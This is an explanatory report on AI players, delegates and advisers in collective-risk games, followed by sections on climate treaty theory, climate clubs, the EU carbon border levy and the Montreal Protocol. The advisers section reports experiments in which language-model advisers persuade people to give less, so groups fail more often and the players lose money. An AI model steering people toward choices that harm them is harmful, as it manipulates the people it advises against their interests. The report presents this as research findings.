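An AI system can take a person's place in a collective-risk game, either as a delegate that carries out a plan its owner sets beforehand or as a player that makes its own choice in each round. It can also be an adviser that tries to change how much a person gives but leaves the decision to them.

### Delegates that follow a plan

Groups often fail because players wait too long, or stop giving when others give little. Players who must commit to a plan before the game can't do either on impulse. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, tested whether committing in advance helps, with the usual six players and a 90% risk of loss. Some participants chose one of five ready-made programs to play for them, and others set a program's rules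 themselves. Of the 23 groups that used programs, 20 reached the target, compared with 8 of the 12 groups whose members played for themselves. If using programs had no effect, a gap at least that large would still occur about one time in five.

A larger experiment was less encouraging. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (2025), Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues recruited 460 people online and put them in groups of four. Each player had 40 coins, and each group had to collect 80 over ten rounds to avoid a 50% risk of losing its remaining coins. Some groups played the game themselves, and others programmed delegates to play for them. In both cases, players in some groups could give 0, 2 or 4 coins a round, while players in other groups could give any whole number from 0 to 4.

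The delegates were tables of rules, not language models. Each participant chose the delegate's first contribution and its response to each average amount the others might have given in the previous round. They also wrote a second set of responses and chose the group total at which the delegate would switch to it. They couldn't change anything once the game had started.

| Groups that reached the target in the first game | Played for themselves | Used delegates |
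|---|---|---|
| Five options a round | 91% | about 50% |
| Three options a round | about 77% | about 75% |

The lack of precision that Terrucha and colleagues describe is a wide scatter in the delegates' totals, even when the totals were right on average. With five options, the average total was very close to 80, but about half of the groups fell short. Suppose one group collects 72 coins and another collects 88. Members of the first group have an average of 22 coins left but only a 50% chance of keeping them, so their expected payoff is 11 coins. Members of the second group keep an average of 18. If both groups had collected exactly 80, their members would have kept an average of 20.

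People who played for themselves could watch the others and make up a shortfall in the last rounds. Nearly nine in ten delegates also had rules for reacting to the others, but nobody could check beforehand that four separate sets of rules would add up to 80. Contributions were also less equal in the groups that used delegates. (At a 50% risk, reaching the target doesn't raise average winnings, so the success rates measure only how well people coordinated.)

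The researchers then surprised the groups with a second game. Before it began, participants could see how the others had programmed their delegates, and those whose group had failed raised their contributions. Groups that had failed while playing for themselves collected less in the second game than those that had succeeded. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that people may see a delegate's low contribution as a mistake rather than a betrayal, so delegation could help sustain cooperation over time. But only seven of the groups playing for themselves had failed, and with five options the delegates still did significantly worse in the second game.

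People may be quicker to blame a machine when they share a group with one. Fernández Domingos and colleagues also formed 16 groups of three people and three programs, and 11 of the groups succeeded. In the five that failed, 12 of the 15 people thought the humans had given more, although the programs had given very slightly more. This mistrust may not affect how people play. In *Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) found that cooperation in mixed groups depended on how members behaved, not on whether they were human.

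### Language models as players

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can play the game by reading the rules and earlier moves and replying with a contribution. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five models under the original rules, with a target of 120 units.

In 1,000 of the games, one model played with five partners that all followed the same fixed script. The partners gave 0, 2 or 4 in every round, or copied the group's average, which in practice meant giving 2. The model saw its partners' moves but did not know they were scripted. The risk of loss ranged from 10% to 90%.

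Because the partners' moves were fixed, Huynh and colleagues could calculate the model's best response exactly. A player with three options in each of ten rounds has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible sequences of moves, and they calculated the average winnings from each sequence at each level of risk. If the partners give nothing, the group cannot reach the target, so the model should give nothing too. If the partners each give 4 units a round, they raise 200 units and meet the target without the model, so it should again give nothing. If they each give 2 units a round, they raise 100, and the group needs another 20 from the model. Giving those 20 units is the better choice only when the risk is above 50%.

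Each cell below shows how much the model gave on average, followed by how much less it could expect to win than with the best response.

| Model | Partners give 0 | Partners give 2 | Partners give 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | gave 7.8, lost 3.7 | gave 21.1, lost 6.4 | gave 15.3, lost 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | gave 13.9, lost 6.5 | gave 20.0, lost 4.8 | gave 10.9, lost 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | gave 8.5, lost 3.7 | gave 20.0, lost 5.1 | gave 4.5, lost 4.5 |
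| Qwen3-235B | gave 29.9, lost 15.1 | gave 18.1, lost 13.3 | gave 20.4, lost 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | gave 30.7, lost 14.7 | gave 29.9, lost 14.7 | gave 32.9, lost 32.9 |

Giving exactly 20 units was a best response in 300 of the 1,000 games, and the models did so in 186 of those. In the other 700, the best response was to give nothing, which no model ever did.

This test is harsh on a player that doesn't know its partners are scripted, because giving early might have encouraged real partners to give more. That reason no longer applies once the player can't change the outcome, which was usually after round 6. Claude, Gemini and GPT almost completely stopped giving at that point, while Qwen and Grok gave another 8 to 16 units per game on average. Some of this later giving may have been due to poor arithmetic, since the prompt didn't show the running total.

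The models adjusted to their partners much more than to the risk. For every model except Grok, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in how much the model gave, while the risk explained at most 5%, even counting its combined effects with partner type. For a player that always made the best response, the risk would have explained 50% by the same measure. Grok's total depended mostly on its first move, which it tended to repeat. About half the time, that move was to give 4.

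Adjusting to partners didn't always help. Qwen gave the most to the partners it should have given up on. With partners who gave 2 units per round, it usually matched them for nine rounds and then gave nothing, which left the group 2 units short of the target in 47 of 50 games. When the risk of loss was 90%, keeping those 2 units meant trading a certain 20 units for a 10% chance of 22.

Games among copies of a single model would not have revealed much of this. In those games, four of the five models gave about 20 units each at every risk above zero, which looks like steady cooperation, but every model except GPT also gave when the risk was zero and the money was wasted. When told that only their own cash mattered, Claude and Gemini gave almost nothing at zero risk but still gave about 20 units at a 10% risk, which strong risk aversion could explain. Only GPT, given that same instruction, gave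 little at 10% and a fair share at 90%.

When asked separately, Claude and Gemini almost always identified whether reaching the target or giving nothing would earn more, but their contributions hardly changed with the risk.

Two models that each look predictable can also do badly together. Six copies of Gemini never missed the target, because nearly all of them gave exactly 2 units every round. When Qwen replaced one of them, only 11 of 30 groups succeeded. The five remaining copies of Gemini left no margin for a partner that stopped giving in the last round.

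### Advisers that persuade

Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, tested what happens when people make the final choice but an AI system tries to influence it. They ran 307 games with 1,283 people, in groups that started with five members. In each of five rounds, every player received 10 tokens, and the group had to contribute an average of six per player to prevent a flood. If it fell short, there was an 80% chance that everyone would lose the tokens they had kept that round. Each player therefore keeps four tokens if everyone gives six, but only two on average if nobody gives anything.

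In four of the six versions, players chose an amount to give, chatted with a language model for at least 30 seconds, and then confirmed or changed their choice. The model tried to persuade them to give either more or less, and everyone in a group had the same kind of adviser. Some advisers tailored their arguments to the player's answers in an earlier test about sharing money with a stranger. In another version, players just read a short message in favour of high contributions.

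| Version | Rounds that met the target, out of 5 | Average contribution | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 3.75 | 6.30 tokens | $0.68 |
| Fixed message | 3.76 | 6.35 | $0.70 |
| Cooperative AI, general | 4.29 | 6.62 | $0.72 |
| Cooperative AI, tailored | 4.20 | 6.57 | $0.71 |
| Selfish AI, general | 2.54 | 5.62 | $0.54 |
| Selfish AI, tailored | 2.04 | 5.41 | $0.49 |

Cooperative advisers added about half a successful round per game, while selfish ones removed 1.2 to 1.7. Selfish advice cut contributions by only 11% to 14%, but many groups had been just above the threshold, so the number of successful rounds fell by a third to almost a half. Selfish advice also hurt the players who received it. A player can gain by giving slightly less if the others don't, but here the whole group heard the same argument.

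The effect of cooperative advice faded after the first round, while that of selfish advice lasted the whole game. Møller and colleagues warn that selfish behaviour may be easier to entrench than cooperation. But the comparison isn't quite even, because groups without an adviser already met the target three-quarters of the time, so cooperative advice could add at most 1.25 successful rounds. Selfish advisers also typically asked players to give two or three tokens fewer, while cooperative advisers asked for only one more. And groups have little reason to give more after meeting the target, but they have a reason to lose trust after missing it. Still, the experiment shows that a selfish adviser can do a lot of damage in a group that would otherwise mostly succeed.

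### Handing over the decision

A group that lets AI decide its contributions should probably aim slightly above the target, or let people correct the total before the game ends. In the six-player game at a 90% risk, contributing one extra unit each would reduce what a player expects to keep by a twentieth, while missing the target would reduce it by about nine-tenths on average.

The group would also need to test how its systems play, because asking about their values is a poor substitute. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared language models' answers in 15 standard tests of preferences with their play in three social dilemmas, including a collective-risk game. The answers did not consistently predict how the models played. Behaviour in one dilemma was a more useful guide to behaviour in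 the others.

One group's careful testing can't stop other people from telling their AI systems to be selfish. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three language models write strategies for users who wanted either a selfish or a public-spirited assistant. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instructions of whoever earned more. In their version of the collective-risk game, half the group had to contribute in each of 20 rounds.

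In the simulation, 82% of users in groups of four and 91% in groups of 64 ended up giving their assistants selfish instructions. On a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%), the small groups scored 57% and the large ones 23%. A group of 64 in which nobody ever contributed would score about 24%, so the assistants did not improve the result for users in the large groups. The simulation assumes that people can see what others earn and will switch instructions freely, which may exaggerate how fast selfishness would spread.

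Selfish players don't always win out when players copy those who do well. Huynh and colleagues simulated a population of agents that switched between their five models and always played in groups of six. In a population of only six, Qwen did best because it gave less than its partners. In a population of 30, Gemini, which gave exactly its fair share, won out at moderate and high risk. A model that makes its own groups fail does less well when it has to compete with agents from other groups.

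These games leave out most of what would make delegation difficult in practice. Everyone knew the target and the rules, and neither the delegates nor the language-model players could negotiate. People with delegates could not overrule them halfway through, as a government using an AI negotiator could. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether AI could help countries agree on a target or divide the cost.

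The particular mistakes may not last either, because Huynh and colleagues chose models that companies might run in large numbers, not the most capable ones, and two of the five had no reasoning mode. More capable models would probably waste less money. But a player that always makes its best response will give nothing whenever the others will pay for everything.

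## Why treaties without an enforcer stay small or weak

No world government can make countries sign a treaty or keep to it, so economists have asked which treaties would be self-enforcing, meaning that no country would gain by leaving or joining. Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco published a theory of such treaties in 1993. Barrett concluded in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that these treaties can do little when many countries share the resource. The simplest case has no threshold, so each cut in emissions reduces the damage a little.

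### How many countries will sign

Suppose each of *N* identical countries can either cut its emissions or not. Cutting costs a country *c* and gives a benefit *b* to every country, including itself. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when *c* is more than *b* but less than *Nb*.

Countries first decide whether to sign a treaty. Those that sign then do whatever is best for them as a group, while the outsiders don't cut. If *k* countries sign and cut, each member gains *kb* − *c* and each outsider gains *kb*. The members therefore cut only if *k* is at least *c*/*b*.

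If a treaty has more members than it needs, one can leave and the rest will still cut. The country that leaves saves *c* and loses only *b*, so it is better off. Members keep leaving until *k* is the smallest whole number that is at least *c*/*b*. Every remaining member is then pivotal, because the others would stop cutting if it left. No outsider wants to join either, since it would give up *c* to gain only *b*.

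For example, suppose there are 100 countries, with *c* = 3.5 and *b* = 1. In a treaty of five, each member gains 1.5, but a country that left would gain 4 from the other four members' cuts. In a treaty of four, each member gains 0.5. If one left, the other three would each lose 0.5 by continuing to cut, so they would stop and the leaver would gain nothing. The stable treaty therefore has four members.

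| | Gain to each member | Gain to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | – | 0 |
| Four countries sign | 0.5 | 4 |
| All 100 countries cut | 96.5 | – |

Each country that cuts adds 96.5 to the world's total gain, so four countries achieve 4% of what full cooperation would. Each outsider also gains eight times as much as each member, so every country would prefer that four others sign.

The size of the treaty depends on *c*/*b*, not on the number of countries. Four countries would sign whether the world had 20 countries or 200, which is why the theory is pessimistic about problems that many countries share. Raising the cost of cutting makes the treaty larger, because it takes more members to make cutting worthwhile.

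| Cost of cutting (*c*) | Members | Share of the possible gain achieved | Gain per country if all 100 cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 2% | 98.5 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 4% | 96.5 |
| 19.5 | 20 | 20% | 80.5 |
| 89.5 | 90 | 90% | 10.5 |

Nearly everyone signs only when full cooperation would bring each country relatively little.

### Broad treaties and deep ones

Real countries also choose how much to cut. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) measures their effort by the carbon price, the amount a government charges emitters for each tonne of carbon dioxide. The best price for the world equals the damage that one more tonne does worldwide. A country thinking only of itself would set a price equal to its own share of that damage. If a tonne does $25 of damage, a country that suffers a fifth of it would set a price of $5.

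If each country's share of the damage matches its share of the world economy, as Nordhaus assumed, the average carbon price without any treaty would be about 12% of the optimal price. Most of the effort to cut emissions would come from the largest economies, as Olson's theory predicts.

Two countries that sign a treaty will take into account the damage their emissions do to each other and raise their carbon prices. As more countries join, the agreed price rises above what each would choose alone, and leaving becomes more tempting. Nordhaus found that, among identical countries, only treaties of two or three members were stable. Ten equal countries would form five pairs and reach a fifth of the best price, compared with a tenth if each acted alone.

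A treaty that requires smaller cuts is easier to sustain. Suppose ten countries each gain 1 from every unit that any of them cuts, and cutting *q* units costs a country *q*²/2. A country acting alone would cut one unit, but the group does best if each country cuts ten.

| Cut required of each member | Gain per country if all ten comply | Gain from leaving if the other nine comply |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
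| 4 | 22.5 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 36 | 18 |
| 10 | 40.5 | 40.5 |

If countries cut four units instead of ten, they still get more than half of the possible gain, and the temptation to leave falls by eight-ninths. A minor penalty or some embarrassment might then be enough to keep them in. Negotiators who want every country to join therefore have a reason to ask for little, as in the Paris Agreement, where countries choose their own targets.

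### Threats and entry conditions

One reply to this theory is that governments deal with each other year after year, so they can punish cheating later. If all 100 countries in the example cut emissions and threatened to stop cutting forever if anyone cheated, a country that cheated would save 2.5 in the first year, then lose 96.5 in every later year. Even a very short-sighted government would comply if it believed the threat.

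But the other 99 countries could still gain 95.5 each per year by continuing without the cheat. If they carried out the threat, they would lose all of that, so they would be tempted to forgive. Nordhaus compares such a punishment to a doomsday device.

Barrett's 1994 paper therefore also modelled a repeated game in which countries make only threats they would not want to renegotiate later. For example, the cheat might have to cut emissions for a year while the other members do not. The other members would each gain 1 that year, compared with *k* − 3.5 if they forgave the cheat at once. They would prefer to punish only if *k* is at most 4.5, which again limits the treaty to four countries.

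A milder punishment could in principle keep all 100 countries in the treaty. Suppose the cheat resumes cutting and three others stop for a year. Those three save 3.5 each and lose 3, so they are willing to punish. The cheat loses 3, slightly more than it gained by cheating. But the 96 innocent countries also lose 3 each, or 288 in total. They could easily pay the three to call off the punishment, so repetition makes larger treaties possible but not secure.

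Negotiators can also add a minimum-participation clause, under which a treaty takes effect only once enough countries have ratified it. The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement each required 55 parties, with members covering at least 55% of the relevant emissions. If our treaty required all 100 countries, any country that refused would stop it from taking effect and so give up 96.5. The prisoner's dilemma would become a coordination game.

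If 99 countries have signed and one holds out, the 99 would rather drop the clause requiring all 100 to join and cut emissions anyway than abandon the treaty. A government that expects this can safely hold out, or demand special treatment in return for signing. The same applies to any clause that requires more than four members, unless something else prevents the signatories from going ahead. Such clauses also govern only how a treaty starts, and members can often withdraw later.

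These clauses are still useful, because a country that cut alone in our example would lose 2.5. With such a clause, it can sign early without having to cut until enough others have joined.

### Payments and cheaper technology

Members could pay outsiders to join. If a fifth country cuts, it loses 2.5 overall, but the four members gain 1 each, so they could pay it 2.5 and still be better off by 1.5 in total. Each of the four would then have a gain of about 0.9, compared with 4 for the country they paid and 5 for each remaining outsider. Every country would rather be paid than pay, so this works only if some countries commit to paying.

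Payments make more sense when countries differ. A rich country that suffers heavy damage might gain a lot by paying for cheap cuts in a poorer one. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010), a paper on reducing space debris, cites work by Barrett and by Matthew McGinty in which differences in costs and benefits could make treaties larger and more valuable.

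Nordhaus warns that payments also give countries something new to fight over. Suppose three countries share a gain of 300 equally, and any two can change the split. Two of them can take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of them a better deal, and any new split can be overturned the same way. Nordhaus therefore prefers a treaty with one carbon price for all countries except the poorest.

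In this model, modestly cheaper technology can make a treaty achieve less. If the cost of cutting falls from 3.5 to 2.5, three countries are enough to make cutting worthwhile, so the stable treaty shrinks from four members to three and the total gain falls from 386 to about 293. Once the cost drops below 1, however, every country cuts for its own benefit and no treaty is needed. This is an argument for research that aims to make clean technology cheaper than the polluting kind, not just cheaper than before.

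Free riding can also affect funding for the research. Carraro and Siniscalco later studied linking a climate treaty to cooperation on research, whose results members can keep to themselves. In our example, a country would join if access to the research were worth more than 2.5 to it. But withholding clean technology from outsiders would increase pollution for everyone, so members might not want to do it.

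### How a climate club would work

A treaty's members can also penalise outsiders through trade, as they did under the ozone treaty. Suppose each member's tariff costs an outsider 0.05 and joining costs a country 2.5 overall. A country is then better off joining once there are more than 50 members. Below this tipping point, countries still prefer to stay out.

Nordhaus proposed a climate club whose members would all charge at least an agreed carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Unlike the threat to stop cutting emissions, the tariff can benefit the members that impose it. A large importer can use a small tariff to push down the price foreign sellers receive, and it also collects the revenue.

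In one of his examples, the other high-income countries have joined a club with a carbon price of $25 a tonne, and the United States is deciding whether to join.

| Yearly effect on the United States | Joins | Stays out |
|---|---|---|
| No tariff | loses $1.2 billion | gains $7.0 billion |
| 4% tariff | gains $35.5 billion | loses $8.6 billion |

The United States is $8.2 billion better off outside the club if there is no tariff, but $44.1 billion better off inside if there is one. Most of that incentive comes from the $36.7 billion in trade gains it would make by taxing imports from countries still outside, and these gains would disappear if everyone joined. Nordhaus also estimates that if all other countries were members and the tariff were 2%, staying out would cost the United States about $10 billion a year in trade. Since it would save $8.2 billion by not joining, it would still be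 better off inside, but by much less.

William Nordhaus simulated 44 versions of a climate club, combining four carbon prices with tariffs on non-members from 0% to 10%, in a world divided into 15 regions. With no tariff, no region joined at any of the four carbon prices.

| Minimum carbon price per tonne | Cut in emissions if every region joined | Effect of the tariff |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | 2% to 3% was enough for the full benefit |
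| $25 | 18% | 2% to 3% was enough for the full benefit |
| $50 | 36% | 5% achieved over 90% of the possible gain |
| $100 | 72% | Even 10% did not bring every region in |

Higher carbon prices are harder to sustain because they make membership more expensive without increasing the tariff's penalty on non-members. In a model like this, where emissions cuts rise in proportion to the price, quadrupling the price makes it roughly sixteen times as expensive to meet. A club could therefore fail when the danger is greatest, if avoiding that danger takes deep cuts. The simulations use the economy and technology of 2011, so cheaper clean energy would improve the results. They also leave out catastrophic thresholds.

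### Retaliation and legality

Nordhaus assumed that non-members wouldn't retaliate. If they responded with tariffs, members could lose their gains from trade. The risk would be greatest early on, when members would still trade mostly with outsiders. A club might then never grow large enough to attract the remaining countries.

His proposal would also conflict with current trade law. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have promised to keep tariffs within agreed limits and not to discriminate between trading partners. Nordhaus wanted to amend these rules to allow the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation. But the WTO usually decides by consensus, so countries that expected to face the tariffs would have to agree to them. He acknowledged that the plan could endanger an open trading system that took decades to build. He presented his results as an extended example, not a draft treaty.

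Barrett (2008) earlier argued, in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, that a climate treaty must make countries both join and comply. He thought trade restrictions strong enough to do this might lack credibility and legitimacy. He proposed instead breaking the problem into separate but linked agreements, for example on individual gases. A workable penalty might be easier to find for one gas or industry than for a whole economy.

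### The EU's carbon border levy

The EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM) is the closest thing to such a penalty now in force. Many European factories need a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. To prevent leakage, the EU has long given free permits to industries that might otherwise lose business to countries with weaker rules. *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026) explains that the border levy is meant to replace those free permits. It began with reporting requirements in 2023 and has been fully in force since January 2026.

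The EU charges importers of certain goods its own carbon price for the emissions from making them, minus any carbon price already paid where they were made. Suppose making a tonne of steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide and the EU price is €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The importer pays €160, or €120 if the exporting country already charges €20 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Importers pay less than this while European producers still receive some free permits. A foreign government that charges its own producers can therefore keep money that would otherwise go to the EU.

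The levy covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. This leaves a gap, because a manufacturer can avoid it by making steel into parts abroad and then shipping the parts to Europe. On 1 December 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament provisionally agreed to add 417 products that contain a lot of steel or aluminium, starting in 2028. As EUbusiness reported in *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026), a product qualifies if it meets three conditions:

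- Carbon makes up at least 5% of its cost.
- Imports supply at least 10% of the EU market.
- Making it produces at least 150,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

The expansion would raise the value of covered imports from €111 billion to €265 billion a year, but the governments and the parliament still have to formally adopt it.

The deal also lets the EU temporarily suspend the levy for some goods in "serious and unforeseen circumstances" (Reuters, 2026, *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy*). Members of the European Parliament had wanted to remove the exemption clause (Silva, 2026, *EU widens CBAM to 417 downstream goods, retains safeguard clause*). They had a point, because exporters have less reason to invest in cleaner production if they think the EU might suspend the levy.

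### How trading partners have responded

Brazil, South Africa, India and China have jointly called carbon border taxes "discriminatory", S&P Global reported. *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)*, a chapter in the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report (2026), traces much of the criticism to the EU's decision to impose its own carbon price on others without their agreement. Poorer countries see this as unfair and as a constraint on their industries, though according to the chapter, those able to make low-carbon goods could gain an advantage. In Nordhaus's simulations, South Africa and India joined clubs least often.

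Russia has taken the EU to the WTO, which set up a panel on 25 September 2026 to hear the case. Russia calls the levy a trade barrier and says the EU's free permits are an illegal export subsidy. Garg (2026), in *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO*, explains that an industry's exports count towards its eligibility for free permits, and WTO rules ban subsidies that depend on exports. The panel would have to decide whether the permits are subsidies and, if so, whether they depend on exports in the prohibited way.

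The EU maintains that both policies are legal. It argues that Russia cannot expect to use WTO rules to get better market access while at war with Ukraine, but it is still taking part in the case (EUROMETAL, *WTO establishes CBAM dispute panel at Russia's request*, 2026). A ruling could affect any country that wants to copy the levy.

India has objected to the levy but is developing its own carbon market. *India, EU agree to continue talks on CBAM issue* (IANS, 2026) reports that India has set targets for emissions per unit of output at 490 industrial sites. At a meeting in October, Indian and EU officials agreed to keep discussing how to recognise each other's carbon pricing. The levy gives India a reason to charge for carbon at home, but that doesn't show the levy caused India's policy.

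### Why the levy is not a club

| | Nordhaus's climate club | The EU's levy |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Persuade countries to join | Prevent leakage |
| Imports charged | Everything from non-members | Listed goods, from most countries |
| Size of the charge | The same percentage on everything | Depends on emissions and any carbon price already paid |
| How to avoid it | Adopt the minimum carbon price | Make the goods cleanly or pay an equal carbon price |
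| Who sets the terms | The members together | The EU alone |

A charge that matches what domestic producers pay is easier to defend as equal treatment than a tariff on everything, but it puts less pressure on other governments. Nordhaus argued that charges based on the carbon in traded goods would do little to make countries join a treaty, because most emissions come from things that never cross a border. The United States, for example, exported less than 1% of its electricity, so a charge on the carbon in those exports would hardly affect its coal plants.

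A country that sells 5% of its steel to Europe could send the output of its cleanest mills there and sell the rest elsewhere, paying a smaller levy without cutting any emissions. The levy may do more to change policy inside the EU, where governments can raise the carbon price with less fear that heavy industry will move abroad.

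## How countries agreed to protect the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best evidence that governments can avert a shared danger without a world government to force them. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, last for decades and drift up to the ozone layer, where they release chlorine that destroys it. Ozone depletion, like climate change, is a total-effort problem, in which the outcome depends on the combined efforts of all countries, so severe free riding was to be expected.

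### From warning to treaty

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could damage the ozone layer. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, as did a few other countries, but other uses kept growing. In March 1985, governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research but not to cutting CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s.

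The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted deep cuts in CFCs, while the European Community, the largest exporter, preferred a cap on production. They compromised on halving CFC use by the late 1990s, and 24 countries and the Community signed the protocol in Montreal on 16 September 1987.

### Why acting alone already paid

White House economists concluded during the negotiations that the benefits of a treaty would far exceed its costs. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency published estimates of the protocol's benefits to the United States up to 2165. Most of the estimated benefit came from avoiding deaths from skin cancer. Barrett later used these estimates to explain the treaty's success.

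| Billions of 1985 dollars | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US makes the cuts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| All parties make the cuts | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |

Estimates this far into the future are very uncertain, but even if the agency had overstated the benefits sixtyfold, the United States would still have gained by acting alone. It would have faced a prisoner's dilemma only if the cost had been between $1,373 billion and $3,575 billion.

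Large countries had reason to make cuts whatever others did, but small ones needed a modest incentive. Suppose a country had 1% of the US population and was otherwise identical. Its cuts would cost $210 million. They would remove only 1% as much pollution as US cuts and protect only 1% as many people, so they would be worth one ten-thousandth of $1,373 billion to it, or about $137 million. The country would lose $73 million by cutting, and it would get almost $36 billion from everyone else's cuts whether it took part or not.

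### What substitutes did to industry's position

CFC makers fought regulation for a decade. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, looked for substitutes in the 1970s but slowed the work around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely. The substitutes would cost several times as much as CFCs, so nobody would buy them while CFCs were legal.

By 1986 American CFC producers expected new limits at home, because an environmental group had sued the government to get them. They supported an international agreement, which would bind their European competitors too. DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. In March 1988, after a scientific panel blamed CFCs for ozone loss, DuPont promised to stop making them. Rules that had threatened its business now favoured companies that could make substitutes, which were mostly the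 existing CFC producers.

### How the protocol works

The protocol's minimum-participation clause allowed it to take effect only after at least 11 countries, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified it. The protocol came into force in January 1989.

The original cuts were too small to stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere, but the parties meet every year and have tightened them repeatedly.

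| Year | Main change |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Halve CFCs by the late 1990s and freeze halons, which are used in fire extinguishers |
| 1990 | End both by 2000, and set up a fund for developing countries |
| 1992 | Bring the end of CFCs forward to 1996, and add limits on HCFCs, a milder substitute |
| 2007 | Bring the end of HCFCs forward by about ten years |
| 2016 | Cut HFCs, a later substitute that warms the climate |

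Adding a new chemical to the Montreal Protocol requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. But a two-thirds majority can speed up the phase-out of a chemical the treaty already covers, and the change binds every party. A government that dislikes the new schedule can't hold out for better terms unless it is prepared to leave the treaty.

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries that used little of the ozone-depleting chemicals ten more years to comply. China and India still did not join at first, and their growing demand for refrigerators could have offset much of the rich countries' cuts. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching to other chemicals.

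Countries outside the treaty also faced trade restrictions. Members stopped buying CFCs from them in 1990. In 1993, members stopped selling them CFCs and began to block imports from them of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A loss of $73 million in trade would have been enough to make joining worthwhile for the small country above. Members also considered a ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics, but decided it was impractical.

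The treaty's members have been fairly gentle with countries that break its rules. Russia announced in 1995 that it would miss the deadline for ending CFCs. The other members restricted its CFC exports, and foreign donors paid to close its CFC factories, which stopped production at the end of 2000.

### The state of the ozone layer

Countries have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that runs the Montreal Protocol. The latest scientific assessment published in full is from 2022, and the next is due at the end of 2026. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives the 2022 forecast that, if policies don't change, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

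The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since the early 1990s, but NOAA (2026), the US oceans and atmosphere agency, ranked the 2026 hole the seventh-largest in 48 years. Unusually strong winds around the Antarctic had kept the air cold enough for ozone to break down. One of the scientists who measured the hole estimated that it would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

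The protocol exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) trace a delay in the ozone layer's recovery to this exemption. Together with debris from spacecraft, these emissions could delay the recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

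### The return of CFC-11

Countries had agreed to stop producing CFC-11, once widely used to make insulating foam, by 2010. Old foam still releases it, so scientists expected emissions to fall slowly. Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in 2018 that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, after 2012, even though countries were reporting almost no production.

The gap in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened, which suggested that the emissions came from the north. At an observatory in Hawaii, air with extra CFC-11 also carried other pollutants typical of East Asia. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11. They used it mainly because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

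Matthew Rigby and colleagues narrowed down the source further in 2019. Stations on the islands of Jeju in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan recorded spikes when the wind blew from the Chinese mainland. The researchers modelled where the air had been and estimated that eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more than before 2013, mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This explained at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. They couldn't locate the rest because much of the world's industry was too far from any station.

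China inspected its foam industry and shut down illegal production, and by 2019 both Chinese and global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier levels. No other country had to impose a penalty. The timing suggests that exposing the emissions helped bring them down, though it also helped that the violators were companies breaking Chinese law rather than the government. Scientists took about five years to notice the problem, using stations they had set up for research rather than to monitor compliance with the treaty.

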